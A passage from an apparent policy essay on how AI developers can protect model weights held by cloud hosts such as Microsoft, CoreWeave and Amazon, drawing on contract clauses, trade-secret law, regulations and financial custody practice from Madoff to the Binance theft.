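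| OpenAI's consumer hardware | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Using OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Allowed, with a limit on computing power until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |
| Clouds that may offer OpenAI's models through an API | Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud, though new products normally come to Azure first |

Microsoft's October announcement groups weights with model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models. None of these counts as research, so the shorter time limit on research does not apply to them. Fortune (2025) likewise understood Microsoft to have rights to the weights of OpenAI's production models until 2032.

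Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use are less clear. The announcement classes those models as research, and Microsoft's rights to research, which last until 2030 at the latest, seem to cover them. But Fortune reported that Microsoft would not get the weights of research models. Outsiders cannot settle this without the contract, and it matters because a developer's strongest model may be unreleased.

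Between the two announcements, OpenAI agreed to a partnership with Amazon. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Microsoft kept its "exclusive license and access" to intellectual property across OpenAI's models and products. The word "access" suggests that Microsoft has the material itself as well as permission to use it, though the statement does not mention weights.

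The Amazon partnership also strained the agreement. According to Quartz (2026), the *Financial Times* had reported that Microsoft was considering suing OpenAI and Amazon over a $50 billion cloud deal. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated instead. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud, so more hosts can have its weights.

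### Use beyond the licence

If an ordinary host has a copy of the weights outside the service it runs, the developer has good reason to suspect theft. A licensed host may have such a copy legitimately, so the developer has to determine whether the host has used the weights for something the licence does not allow.

If a Microsoft engineer copied the weights of a released OpenAI model to a research cluster and studied them to improve MAI, Microsoft's own family of models, this might or might not be a breach. It could depend on the date, how much computing power went into the new model and the wording of the licence. The October terms allow Microsoft to use OpenAI's technology in its own attempt at AGI. The limit on computing power was then far above what the leading models needed, so it restricted very little.

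Most controls against theft would not help here. A log would show an engineer opening a file he was allowed to open. A second person could approve the request in good faith, and a limit on outgoing data would not matter if the file never left Microsoft. Confidential computing cannot hide weights that the host has a right to read. OpenAI would instead need to know what Microsoft trained, with how much computing power and from what material. The companies have not announced any right for OpenAI to inspect records of that training.

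Microsoft and OpenAI have also not said what happens to Microsoft's copies after 2032. Microsoft could delete the files, but its engineers would still remember what they learned from them.

Microsoft has little reason to steal OpenAI models that its licence already lets it use. As a large shareholder, it would also lose money if it damaged OpenAI. These are good reasons to expect Microsoft to respect the agreement, but they don't apply to a host that has neither a licence nor a stake.

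### Microsoft and G42

When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024, it had to consider what G42 might take from it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had worried about G42's ties to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and the *New York Times* reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

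Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Only the two companies are parties to it, but they negotiated it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. It commits them to follow American and international rules on trade, security and the responsible use of AI. The companies did not publish the text, but Smith described parts of the arrangement to Reuters in May 2024.

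| Subject | What Smith or Microsoft made public |
|---|---|
| Location of weights | A later phase could move advanced chips and model weights to the Emirates |
| Access | Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with restricted entry |
| Enforcement | Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London and pursue G42's assets in other countries |
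| Inspection | No inspector or timetable named |

Smith considered the vault because weights could not yet stay encrypted while a model was running, and he thought a promising technical solution was at least a year away. Physical separation is a sensible precaution against G42's ordinary staff, but how well it works against G42's management depends on who guards the inner door.

The London clause means Microsoft does not have to rely on Emirati courts. But it gives Microsoft a claim against G42, not against the Emirati state, which could pressure anyone working in the country. Because the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, a developer whose model runs on Azure in the Emirates depends on Microsoft to enforce it.

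In November 2025, Smith wrote that American licences had let Microsoft bring in chips equivalent to 21,500 of NVIDIA's A100 processors, and that the government had since approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft was using its chips there to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Any closed model that runs on those chips has its weights in the country. Microsoft and G42 also announced another 200 megawatts of capacity through Khazna, G42's data centre company. Microsoft hosts the developers that use this capacity, but depends on Khazna for the building.

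### Export rules for weights

For a few months, the United States planned to regulate such transfers directly. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, was the first American export control written for model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, except those that anyone can download. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies had easier terms. The Emirates were not one of these allies, so a developer would generally have needed a licence to give an Emirati company the weights of a covered model.

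Most of the requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, arguing that the rule would hold back American companies and offend friendly countries. Chips still needed licences, which the government could grant with conditions. In November 2025, for example, it approved sales of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

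After the withdrawal, protecting weights abroad depended more on private contracts and on conditions in individual chip licences. Officials can make these conditions strict and fit them to a particular data centre. But a developer may not know what its host has promised the government, whereas the old rule would have given every company the same published requirements.

### What a hosting contract can say

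CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is a clearer example of hosting, because CoreWeave has no known licence to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI rents whole machines, and CoreWeave's technicians do the hands-on repairs. The readable clauses on customer data do not mention weights, but they cover any files OpenAI stores or creates on the machines, which should include the weights.

CoreWeave promises not to access, use or share those files except where the law requires it. It may not reverse engineer them, make anything derived from them or distribute them. It may handle the files only to provide the service. Some exceptions for jointly agreed development work are redacted.

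OpenAI may also test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, including by trying to break in. It must give CoreWeave the results and keep them confidential. This right is valuable because it lets a developer look for failures of tenant isolation without waiting for a firm like SemiAnalysis to do so. The tests would reveal much less about what CoreWeave's management or technicians do.

If OpenAI wants stricter security than the current standard, CoreWeave treats this as a request for a new feature. If the change is practicable, OpenAI pays its cost plus a margin. Tamper-evident seals or independent inspectors would probably fall under this clause unless the companies had already agreed on them.

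CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta gives the host more freedom. CoreWeave may access Meta's data where necessary to provide the service, and may also access information to deal with fraud, security problems or technical faults. Meta can cut off CoreWeave's access to its data if it reasonably concludes that CoreWeave has broken the agreement. CoreWeave needs Meta's approval to tell outsiders about a security incident, unless the law requires disclosure. A similar clause in a developer's contract would let the developer decide whether the public heard about a theft, which is another reason not to conclude much from the lack of known cases.

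| Clause | Public example from a contract or standard terms | In the public accounts of Microsoft's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | CoreWeave may use OpenAI's and Meta's files only to provide the service | A limit on computing power when Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI |
| Separation of staff | OpenAI's terms for professional services subcontractors | None |
| Audit or inspection | OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems | None |
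| Notice of a breach | CoreWeave must notify OpenAI and Meta | None |
| Notice of a government demand | CoreWeave must notify OpenAI and Meta, where the law allows | None |
| Deletion | Zero retention for OpenAI; deletion at Meta's request | None |
| Damages | CoreWeave covers claims by third parties after a security incident | Financial penalties against G42 |

The companies may have agreed privately on any of the missing terms. Such terms are common in commercial contracts, and it would be surprising if Microsoft and OpenAI had none of them.

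Under the staff clause in OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures*, a subcontractor's employees may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI approves in writing. No published contract applies this rule to a host. At Microsoft or Amazon, an equivalent clause would keep the engineers who maintain a developer's machines off the teams that build the host's own models, but it would not cover an executive who manages both groups.

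In a contract exhibit, CoreWeave agrees to pay damages when a third party sues its customer over a security incident. That would help if users sued over stolen conversations, but it does not cover the developer's own loss from stolen weights. Hosting contracts also generally cap what the host can owe, often at about a year's fees. A developer could instead negotiate a fixed sum for any unauthorised copy, so that it would not have to prove what the weights were worth.

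### Trade-secret law

Besides relying on the contract, a developer can use the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Act lets a company sue over the theft or unauthorised use of information that has economic value because it is secret, if the company took reasonable steps to protect it. Closed model weights should qualify. Because the Act covers unauthorised use, it can apply to a host that received the weights legitimately and then broke a duty to limit their use.

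A court can order the host to stop using the weights and to compensate the developer for its losses and for the host's gains. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. In extraordinary cases, it can order officials to seize property without warning the host. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a company can be fined up to the greater of $5 million or three times the value of the secret.

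Under the Act, reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper ways to learn a secret. A host that builds its own models could therefore argue that its engineers found a technique themselves. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave bans reverse engineering, so doing it could still be a breach of contract. The contract can do little about claims of independent discovery, because the developer would have to show where the host's idea came from.

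A developer must also sue within three years of discovering the theft, or of when it should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. This gives the developer some protection against a host that hides what it did, but the developer still needs evidence, most of which the host has.

### How strong the deterrent is

A host's management has strong financial reasons to behave well. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent company, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

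The SpaceX agreement allows a rough calculation. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). About 30 payments remain, or $37.5 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a host in this position would lose only those payments if anyone discovered that it had copied the weights:

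Expected loss = chance of discovery × $37.5 billion

With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $3.75 billion, nearly twenty times the reported computing cost of training Gemini Ultra. At 1% it is $375 million, which a company might accept if the weights would save it several months of work. The real deterrent could be larger, because the calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, or smaller, because the host could rent the same machines to somebody else while computing power is scarce.

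The threat of losing the contract also does little to deter individuals, because an employee who sells the weights can keep the money while his employer bears the loss. He faces prison, but Linwei Ding's sentence of less than a year for stealing Google's trade secrets may not deter someone who expects to be paid millions.

The developer also depends on the host. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of its committed spending regardless of how much computing it uses. A serious breach by the host would usually release a customer from such a contract, but a developer that still needs the computers might prefer a quiet settlement to a public lawsuit. A host that expects to settle has less to fear from breaching the contract.

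Owning shares in a developer may give a host more reason to protect its weights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. These partners presumably include Amazon and Google, which lose money if Anthropic loses value, although their own AI businesses might gain.

These remedies work only after someone has discovered the breach. A judge can order a host to delete a copy but cannot easily confirm that no other copy exists, and damages cannot restore lost secrecy. Contracts and trade-secret law are probably a good defence against a decision by the management of a large, solvent company to misuse the weights. They are much weaker against a thief who does not expect to be caught, and almost useless against a foreign intelligence service.

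### Amazon's reported warning about Claude

A host can also act against a developer's interests without accessing its weights. In June 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who had raised concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior US officials (Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, 2026). The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported Jassy's concerns earlier the same day.

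The export control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came the same week. It barred all foreign nationals from both models because officials believed users could get around a safeguard against using them to find security holes. Anthropic replied that this workaround had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

Amazon did not confirm that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic. A spokesperson said governments often ask the company about possible security risks and that Amazon does not share details of those discussions. The report relies on one unnamed source and does not establish that Jassy's concerns led to the order.

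If the report is right, Amazon may have had good reasons. Its cloud serves governments and companies that a model skilled at hacking could harm, and someone who sees a danger should be able to report it. But Amazon was also Anthropic's investor, distributor and competitor. The order took Anthropic's newest models off the market, so Amazon also lost its sales of them on Bedrock.

No common hosting clause clearly covers a host that warns officials about a model's abilities. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave restricts what the host may do with confidential information and customer files, but a general warning may contain neither. A developer could ask its host to give notice before issuing such a warning. Forbidding the warning altogether would be a bad idea, because the public has an interest in hearing about dangerous models. Developers probably have to accept that a host may disagree with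 them about what is safe and may have influence with the government.

### Government demands

A government can also demand the files themselves. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant or order can require an American cloud company to produce data it controls, even if stored abroad. Lawmakers were thinking mainly of emails and similar records, but the same rules could plausibly cover a developer's files in a cloud account. No public case has tested this for model weights.

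CoreWeave has agreed to tell OpenAI before it gives data to the authorities and to help OpenAI seek a protective order. It makes a similar promise to Meta, as far as the law permits. Notice gives the developer a chance to go to court before the host hands over the files. But a court can forbid the host to tell its customer, and no contract overrides such an order if it is lawful. Keeping the decryption keys from the host would then protect the developer better than a promise of notice, because the host could hand over only encrypted files. Officials could still take over a running machine or order the developer to release the keys.

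### California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer or modification "by internal or external parties". This wording avoids the dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky because it covers a host's staff whether they count as insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a minimum level of protection, but a developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

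Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a host copied Claude's weights to study them, Anthropic would probably not have to report it under this provision.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, goes further. The code helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure. Signatories have to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. They also agree to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and limit who can enter the data centres. For weights in use,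 the code lists confidential computing "as appropriate", so a developer could decide that it is not yet practical.

The code also includes regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people and devices. A developer that rents its machines needs the host's help to meet this commitment, so it has a reason to ask for inspection rights in the contract. If someone steals the weights in a serious security breach, the developer should send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it, even if nobody has been hurt. The report goes to the regulator rather than the public.

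## How finance protects assets held by a custodian

A contract can forbid a host from copying a developer's weights, but it doesn't give the developer a reliable way to check whether the host has complied. Finance has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Investors usually leave their shares and bonds with a custodian, typically a bank or a broker, which holds the assets without owning them. Several overlapping checks make it hard for anyone, including the custodian, to take the assets unnoticed.

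Usually, an investment adviser decides what to buy and sell, while a separate company, the custodian, holds the assets. An adviser who wants to steal the assets has to get the custodian to release them, and a dishonest custodian has to deceive both the adviser and the clients.

### The American custody rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, has had a custody rule since 1962, according to Proskauer's *Regulation of Custodial Practices Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940*. The rule applies to registered advisers who hold clients' money or securities or have the power to take them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), such an adviser commits a fraudulent act by having custody without the required safeguards, so the SEC can act before anything goes missing. The SEC still enforces the rule, and Davis Polk's *Investment Management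 Funds Regulatory Update* (2026) reports charges against two advisers.

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Qualified custodian | A bank, broker or similar regulated institution holds the assets |
| Separate accounts | Each client has an account, or clients share one that contains only clients' assets |
| Statements | The custodian reports to clients directly at least every quarter |
| Surprise examination | An independent accountant checks the assets once a year, on a date the adviser does not know |
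| Reports to the regulator | The accountant must tell the SEC about a serious discrepancy within one business day |

For the surprise examination, the accountant confirms the holdings with the custodian and with clients rather than relying on the adviser's papers. Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to Investment Adviser Custody Rule* explains that some investment funds can send their investors audited accounts instead of undergoing this examination. The SEC can also inspect an adviser's records.

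Separate accounts protect clients from a firm's bankruptcy as well as from theft by the firm. Because the assets never belonged to the firm, its creditors generally have no claim on them.

Custodians and brokers also reconcile their records by regularly comparing them with records that someone else keeps. Most American securities are registered at a central depository, so a broker can compare its books with the depository's. If the broker's books show 1,000 shares and the depository's show 990, someone has to explain the missing ten.

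An adviser may use a related company as custodian, or act as custodian itself if it qualifies. In either case, it needs a yearly report on the custodian's internal controls from an accountant whom the national audit regulator inspects. The SEC added these requirements in 2009, after the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. Those were the last major changes to the rule, according to Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule*.

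The SEC's *Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets* (2023) proposed a broader replacement for the existing custody rule, but the agency withdrew it in June 2025, according to Bressler's *Custody Rule or Perhaps the Safeguarding Rule Is Back* (2026). On 1 October 2026 the SEC made a new proposal, largely about crypto assets, as *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) reports. The public can comment until 7 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds*, and the existing rule stays in force in the meantime.

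### Madoff, MF Global and FTX

Three well-known failures show what each safeguard is for.

| Firm | What it did | Customers' loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff, 2008 | Invented the assets it claimed to hold | Almost $20 billion paid in, and about $65 billion on the statements | About 94% of losses for those who claimed from the US government's victim fund |
| MF Global, 2011 | Used customers' money to meet its own obligations | About $1.6 billion missing | All of it |
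| FTX, 2022 | Let an affiliate use customers' assets | About $8 billion | About 119% of what most accounts were worth in November 2022, under the bankruptcy plan |

Madoff told clients that he was trading shares in large American companies, but he bought nothing for them and paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. His own brokerage was the custodian, so the firm that supposedly held the shares also wrote the statements. It still counted as a qualified custodian because it was a registered brokerage. His auditor was a tiny practice that could not have checked a business of that size.

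A single question to the central depository would have exposed Madoff. He gave SEC investigators his account number there in May 2006, but they did not follow up. The SEC's inspector general later found that the account had held less than $24 million of the shares he claimed to trade, while his records for just one client fund showed about $2.5 billion.

A developer whose model runs on Bedrock also gets its information from the company that holds the asset, and it has no depository to check that information with. The developer therefore might not be able to tell accurate records from falsified ones, though this is no reason to suspect AWS of wrongdoing.

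MF Global, a futures broker, kept customers' money in accounts separate from its own. In October 2011, after large bets on European government bonds, it ran short of cash and took money from those accounts. One transfer was for $200 million, most of which covered the firm's overdraft at JPMorgan in London. JPMorgan asked for written assurance that the transfer was proper, but MF Global never signed it. The separation depended on MF Global's own staff, who were able to move money out of the accounts. Customers did not get all their money back until 2014.

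Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a company that traded for its own profit. FTX exempted Alameda from limits that applied to other customers, so Alameda could run up an enormous debt to the exchange and spend their deposits. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

FTX's customers did well in dollar terms because the bankrupt company owned valuable investments, including a stake in Anthropic that sold for about $1.3 billion. But the repayment plan valued accounts at the prices of November 2022, when a bitcoin cost about $17,000. By the time a judge approved the plan in October 2024, the price was above $60,000, so someone who had left one bitcoin at FTX would receive enough to buy about a third of a bitcoin.

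Of the three, FTX is the most useful comparison for a host that builds its own models. Alameda stood to gain from FTX customers' assets, much as a host's research division could gain from a developer's weights, and the same management controlled both companies. Financial regulators address this conflict of interest partly by limiting what a custodian may do with the assets. In September 2025, SEC staff accepted state-chartered trust companies as crypto custodians under certain conditions. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, these include limits on re-lending clients' assets, segregation of those assets, audited accounts and reports on internal controls.

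### When the asset is a secret key

The private key to a crypto wallet is a long secret number, and anyone who knows it can move the coins in the wallet. A key can be copied without changing the original, so it is hard for a custodian to prove that nobody else has it. In 2023 the SEC pointed to the possibility that anyone could transfer a private key, according to a commentary on JD Supra. Because it can be copied this way, a key is more like a file of model weights than like a share.

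The use of a stolen key is easier to detect than the use of stolen weights. Moving coins changes a public ledger that the owner can watch, so the theft becomes visible within minutes, but a thief who runs stolen weights on his own machines leaves no such record.

Owners try not to depend on one person with one key. With *multiple signatures*, several people each have their own key, and the wallet releases coins only if enough of them sign, for example two out of three. With a *split key*, several people each hold a share of a single key, and each share is useless alone.

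A small example shows how splitting works. Suppose the key is the number 7. Its owner picks a straight line that starts at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives three people one point each:

| Person | Point on the line |
|---|---|
| A | *x* = 1, *y* = 10 |
| B | *x* = 2, *y* = 13 |
| C | *x* = 3, *y* = 16 |

Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it starts at 7. One person alone learns nothing, because a line from any starting value could pass through that person's point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. In this version, the complete key exists on one machine whenever somebody uses it. Newer methods let the holders produce a signature together without ever assembling the key.

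Either method greatly reduces the risk from a single bad or careless person. Suppose each of three signers has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, and these chances are independent. The chance that at least two are compromised is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The calculation fails if one weakness affects all the signers. A criminal who can bribe one employee may be able to bribe several, as happened with Coinbase's support agents, and signers often use the same software.

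#### Bybit's approvals

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from the exchange Bybit. Bybit kept the wallet's keys offline and required several people to approve any transfer.

Signers at the exchange Bybit approved transfers through a website run by an outside supplier, Safe. Security firms that Bybit hired found that intruders had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the website. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of one of those wallets. The investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

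All of Bybit's signers relied on the same screen. If a shared system like this has a 2% chance of being compromised, the overall risk is at least 2%, no matter how many signers there are.

Bybit replaced the missing ether within about three days, largely with loans and purchases, so its customers lost nothing. Very little of the stolen money came back. In April, its chief executive said less than 4% had been frozen and more than a quarter could no longer be traced.

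#### Binance's signing service

The largest known theft from a crypto exchange took place on 29 October 2026 at Binance, the biggest exchange. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, puts the total at $6.34 billion. In September, an engineer had downloaded a malicious assignment during a fake job interview. The intruders moved from his device to two others and used stolen credentials to access an internal service that signs transactions. They apparently did not need to copy the keys for the first transfers, because the service would sign them. Binance and American agencies blame North Korea, which denies it. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*, reports the same causes and adds that Binance has since rebuilt the affected systems.

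The first transfers, worth almost $400 million, set off an alert. While staff investigated, another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left, and about 50 more transactions followed. Binance said it had lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke access.

The $6.3 billion includes frozen assets, which the thieves could not keep. Binance put these at about $3 billion the day after the theft, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (2026), and later at $2.85 billion. Much of this was in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for dollars and can block particular wallets. White's *Binance hacked for around as much as $5.5 billion, some frozen* reports that Tether froze at least $1.567 billion of roughly $1.768 billion in its tokens, and Circle froze around $800 million of $823 million.

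Binance promised to cover customers' losses from its own funds. By 31 October it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). When withdrawals resumed the next day, customers withdrew a net $3.6 billion, which Claims Journal's *Binance Details $3.6 Billion in Net Outflows After Cyber Theft* (2026) describes as a relatively soft blow. A host might likewise keep most of its customers after a theft of weights, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on reputational damage as a deterrent.

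### Where weights differ from money

Reconciliation detects theft because a stolen share is missing from where it was held. If someone copied one of 1,000 weight files, even a perfect reconciliation would miss the theft, because all 1,000 files would still be there.

A developer could instead count key releases, if its weights run under confidential computing and it controls the key service. Each machine then needs a key before it can start the model, so the developer can compare keys released with the host's record of machine starts. If the service has released 1,000 keys to a host that has recorded only 990 starts, the ten unexplained releases would deserve an investigation. This check could catch a rogue engineer who started an extra machine, but the host's management could evade it by changing the records to match. It would also miss anyone who read the weights out of a machine that was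 supposed to be running.

Money is also replaceable. The customers of MF Global, Bybit and Binance could recover what they had lost because one dollar or bitcoin is as good as another. A developer could receive billions in damages, but the thief would still have the model. Tether and Circle froze tokens they had issued, but no one can freeze a copied model that way, because running it doesn't require the developer's permission.

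Unlike money, weights are of little use to a thief who gets only a small part of them. The first $400 million to leave Binance would have been worth $400 million to the thieves even if they had got nothing more, but the first 6% of a file of weights is nearly worthless because a model with most of its numbers missing does not work. An alarm that stops a theft partway therefore helps a developer much more than it helps a bank, provided the transfer is slow enough for somebody to react. Egress limits rely on this, although a host's management can bypass them.

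Securities can sit untouched for years, and cryptocurrency exchanges keep most of their coins in "cold" wallets, whose keys are offline. Even Bybit's cold wallet was exposed mainly when somebody needed to move coins out of it. The weights of a popular model, however, are in use all day on many machines. A developer could store a retired model offline with a split key, and perhaps an unreleased model that nobody is testing, but not the models that earn its revenue.

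Banks and hosts also differ in how they could profit from misusing what they hold. A bank that holds Apple shares for a client could do so only by selling, lending or pledging them, all of which leave a trace in somebody's records. A host that builds its own models could profit just from studying a developer's weights. Custody rules mainly protect possession, but a developer also needs to keep its weights secret.

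Finance still offers some guidance for owners who cannot find an independent custodian. New crypto assets may have no qualified custodian for many months. Brennan and Stolkin (2025), in *Custody Rule Modernization*, argued that advisers with suitable safeguards should be able to protect such assets without one. The SEC's October proposal would allow this in limited circumstances. An adviser would have to establish in writing every quarter that no qualified custodian was available, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), an opinion piece by a bitcoin owner who goes through the SEC's text. AI developers face a similar shortage because few companies without their own models can supply gigawatts of computing power. The proposal would require extra controls and outside checks when no independent custodian is available, and a developer could also demand these.

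### What a developer could borrow

#### Separation between companies

MF Global's separate accounts failed because one firm could move money between them. Dividing control between an adviser and an outside custodian protects assets better because neither can release them alone. Similarly, the host could store the encrypted weights while the developer, or a company with no ties to the host, controls the key.

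#### Approval from both sides

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to its weights. The SEC's October proposal would likewise require two people to authorise every transaction, but both could work for the adviser. A developer worried about its host needs one of the two approvals to come from the developer itself.

The SEC considered a similar arrangement for crypto, in which the client would hold part of the key and the adviser could not move assets without it. Bureaucracy Times reports that the agency expected this to reduce the risk of unauthorised transfers by the adviser, but had three objections. Clients who lost their part of the key could lose the asset forever. They might also look after it badly, and waiting for their consent could slow an adviser who trades often. The proposed rule would instead bar the adviser from sharing any part of the key with the client.

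These objections are weaker for weights. A developer that loses its share of the key can encrypt another copy of the model under a new key, so it loses some time but not the model. A frontier developer should also be at least as good at guarding a key as most investors. Delay matters less because a machine normally needs the key only when it loads the model. An arrangement that the SEC rejected for crypto may therefore suit weights better. However, it protects the weights only until a machine decrypts them, after which the developer depends on the hardware to protect them.

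The Bybit theft also shows that the developer must review host engineers' requests on a system it controls. If it reviews them on the host's website, anyone who can alter that website can make a harmful request look routine.

#### Surprise inspections

An accountant can check a custodian's holdings by examining a modest sample of accounts, because a large fraud usually affects many accounts, and the sample should include some of them. A theft of weights may need only one machine or one connected group of machines, so a similar sample could miss it.

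Suppose a host has 10,000 machines and an inspector opens 100 at random. If someone has tampered with 100 of the 10,000, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If someone has tampered with only one, the chance is 1%. Random visits would still make tampering riskier, because the person responsible would not know when to remove a device. But the visits work far better with seals or continuous monitoring than alone.

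#### Reports from outsiders

Audit reports on a custodian's controls are probably the financial safeguard that applies best to model weights. Many cloud companies already commission general security reports from outside auditors. A developer could ask for one that specifically covers its weights and tests whether the controls worked throughout the year. NCC Group's review of Nitro, by contrast, covered only the design.

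The duty to report problems is also worth copying. An accountant who finds a serious discrepancy in a surprise examination has to tell the SEC within one business day, even if the adviser objects. A hosting contract could require the auditor to tell the developer at the same time as the host. Otherwise, the host's management would learn of a problem first and might not tell the developer.

Cost is not much of an obstacle to reports of this kind. The SEC estimates that its proposed safeguards for self-custody would cost about $434,000 per adviser per year, according to Bureaucracy Times. A report on a frontier model would cost more, especially if it included hardware inspections, but it would still cost very little compared with a frontier developer's hosting bills.

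#### A custodian for weights

There seems to be no detailed public proposal to place a frontier developer's weights with an independent custodian. The closest arrangement in name is software escrow, in which a third party keeps a supplier's source code and gives it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business. Some escrow firms now advertise this service for AI models. Escrow protects customers against losing access to a product, but it does little to stop a host from copying a model it is already running.

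Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed something closer to multiple signatures in January 2025. Large AI chips would keep running only if they received signatures from three international bodies every week. He wanted to be able to pause dangerous AI development, not prevent theft, and the signatures would control the hardware without hiding the weights. But requiring a host's machines to renew their permission regularly would give a developer more control than handing over a key once.

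An independent custodian could hold the keys or an encrypted backup. To take over from the host, it would need enough computers to run the model, and having them would make it another host with privileged access to the weights.
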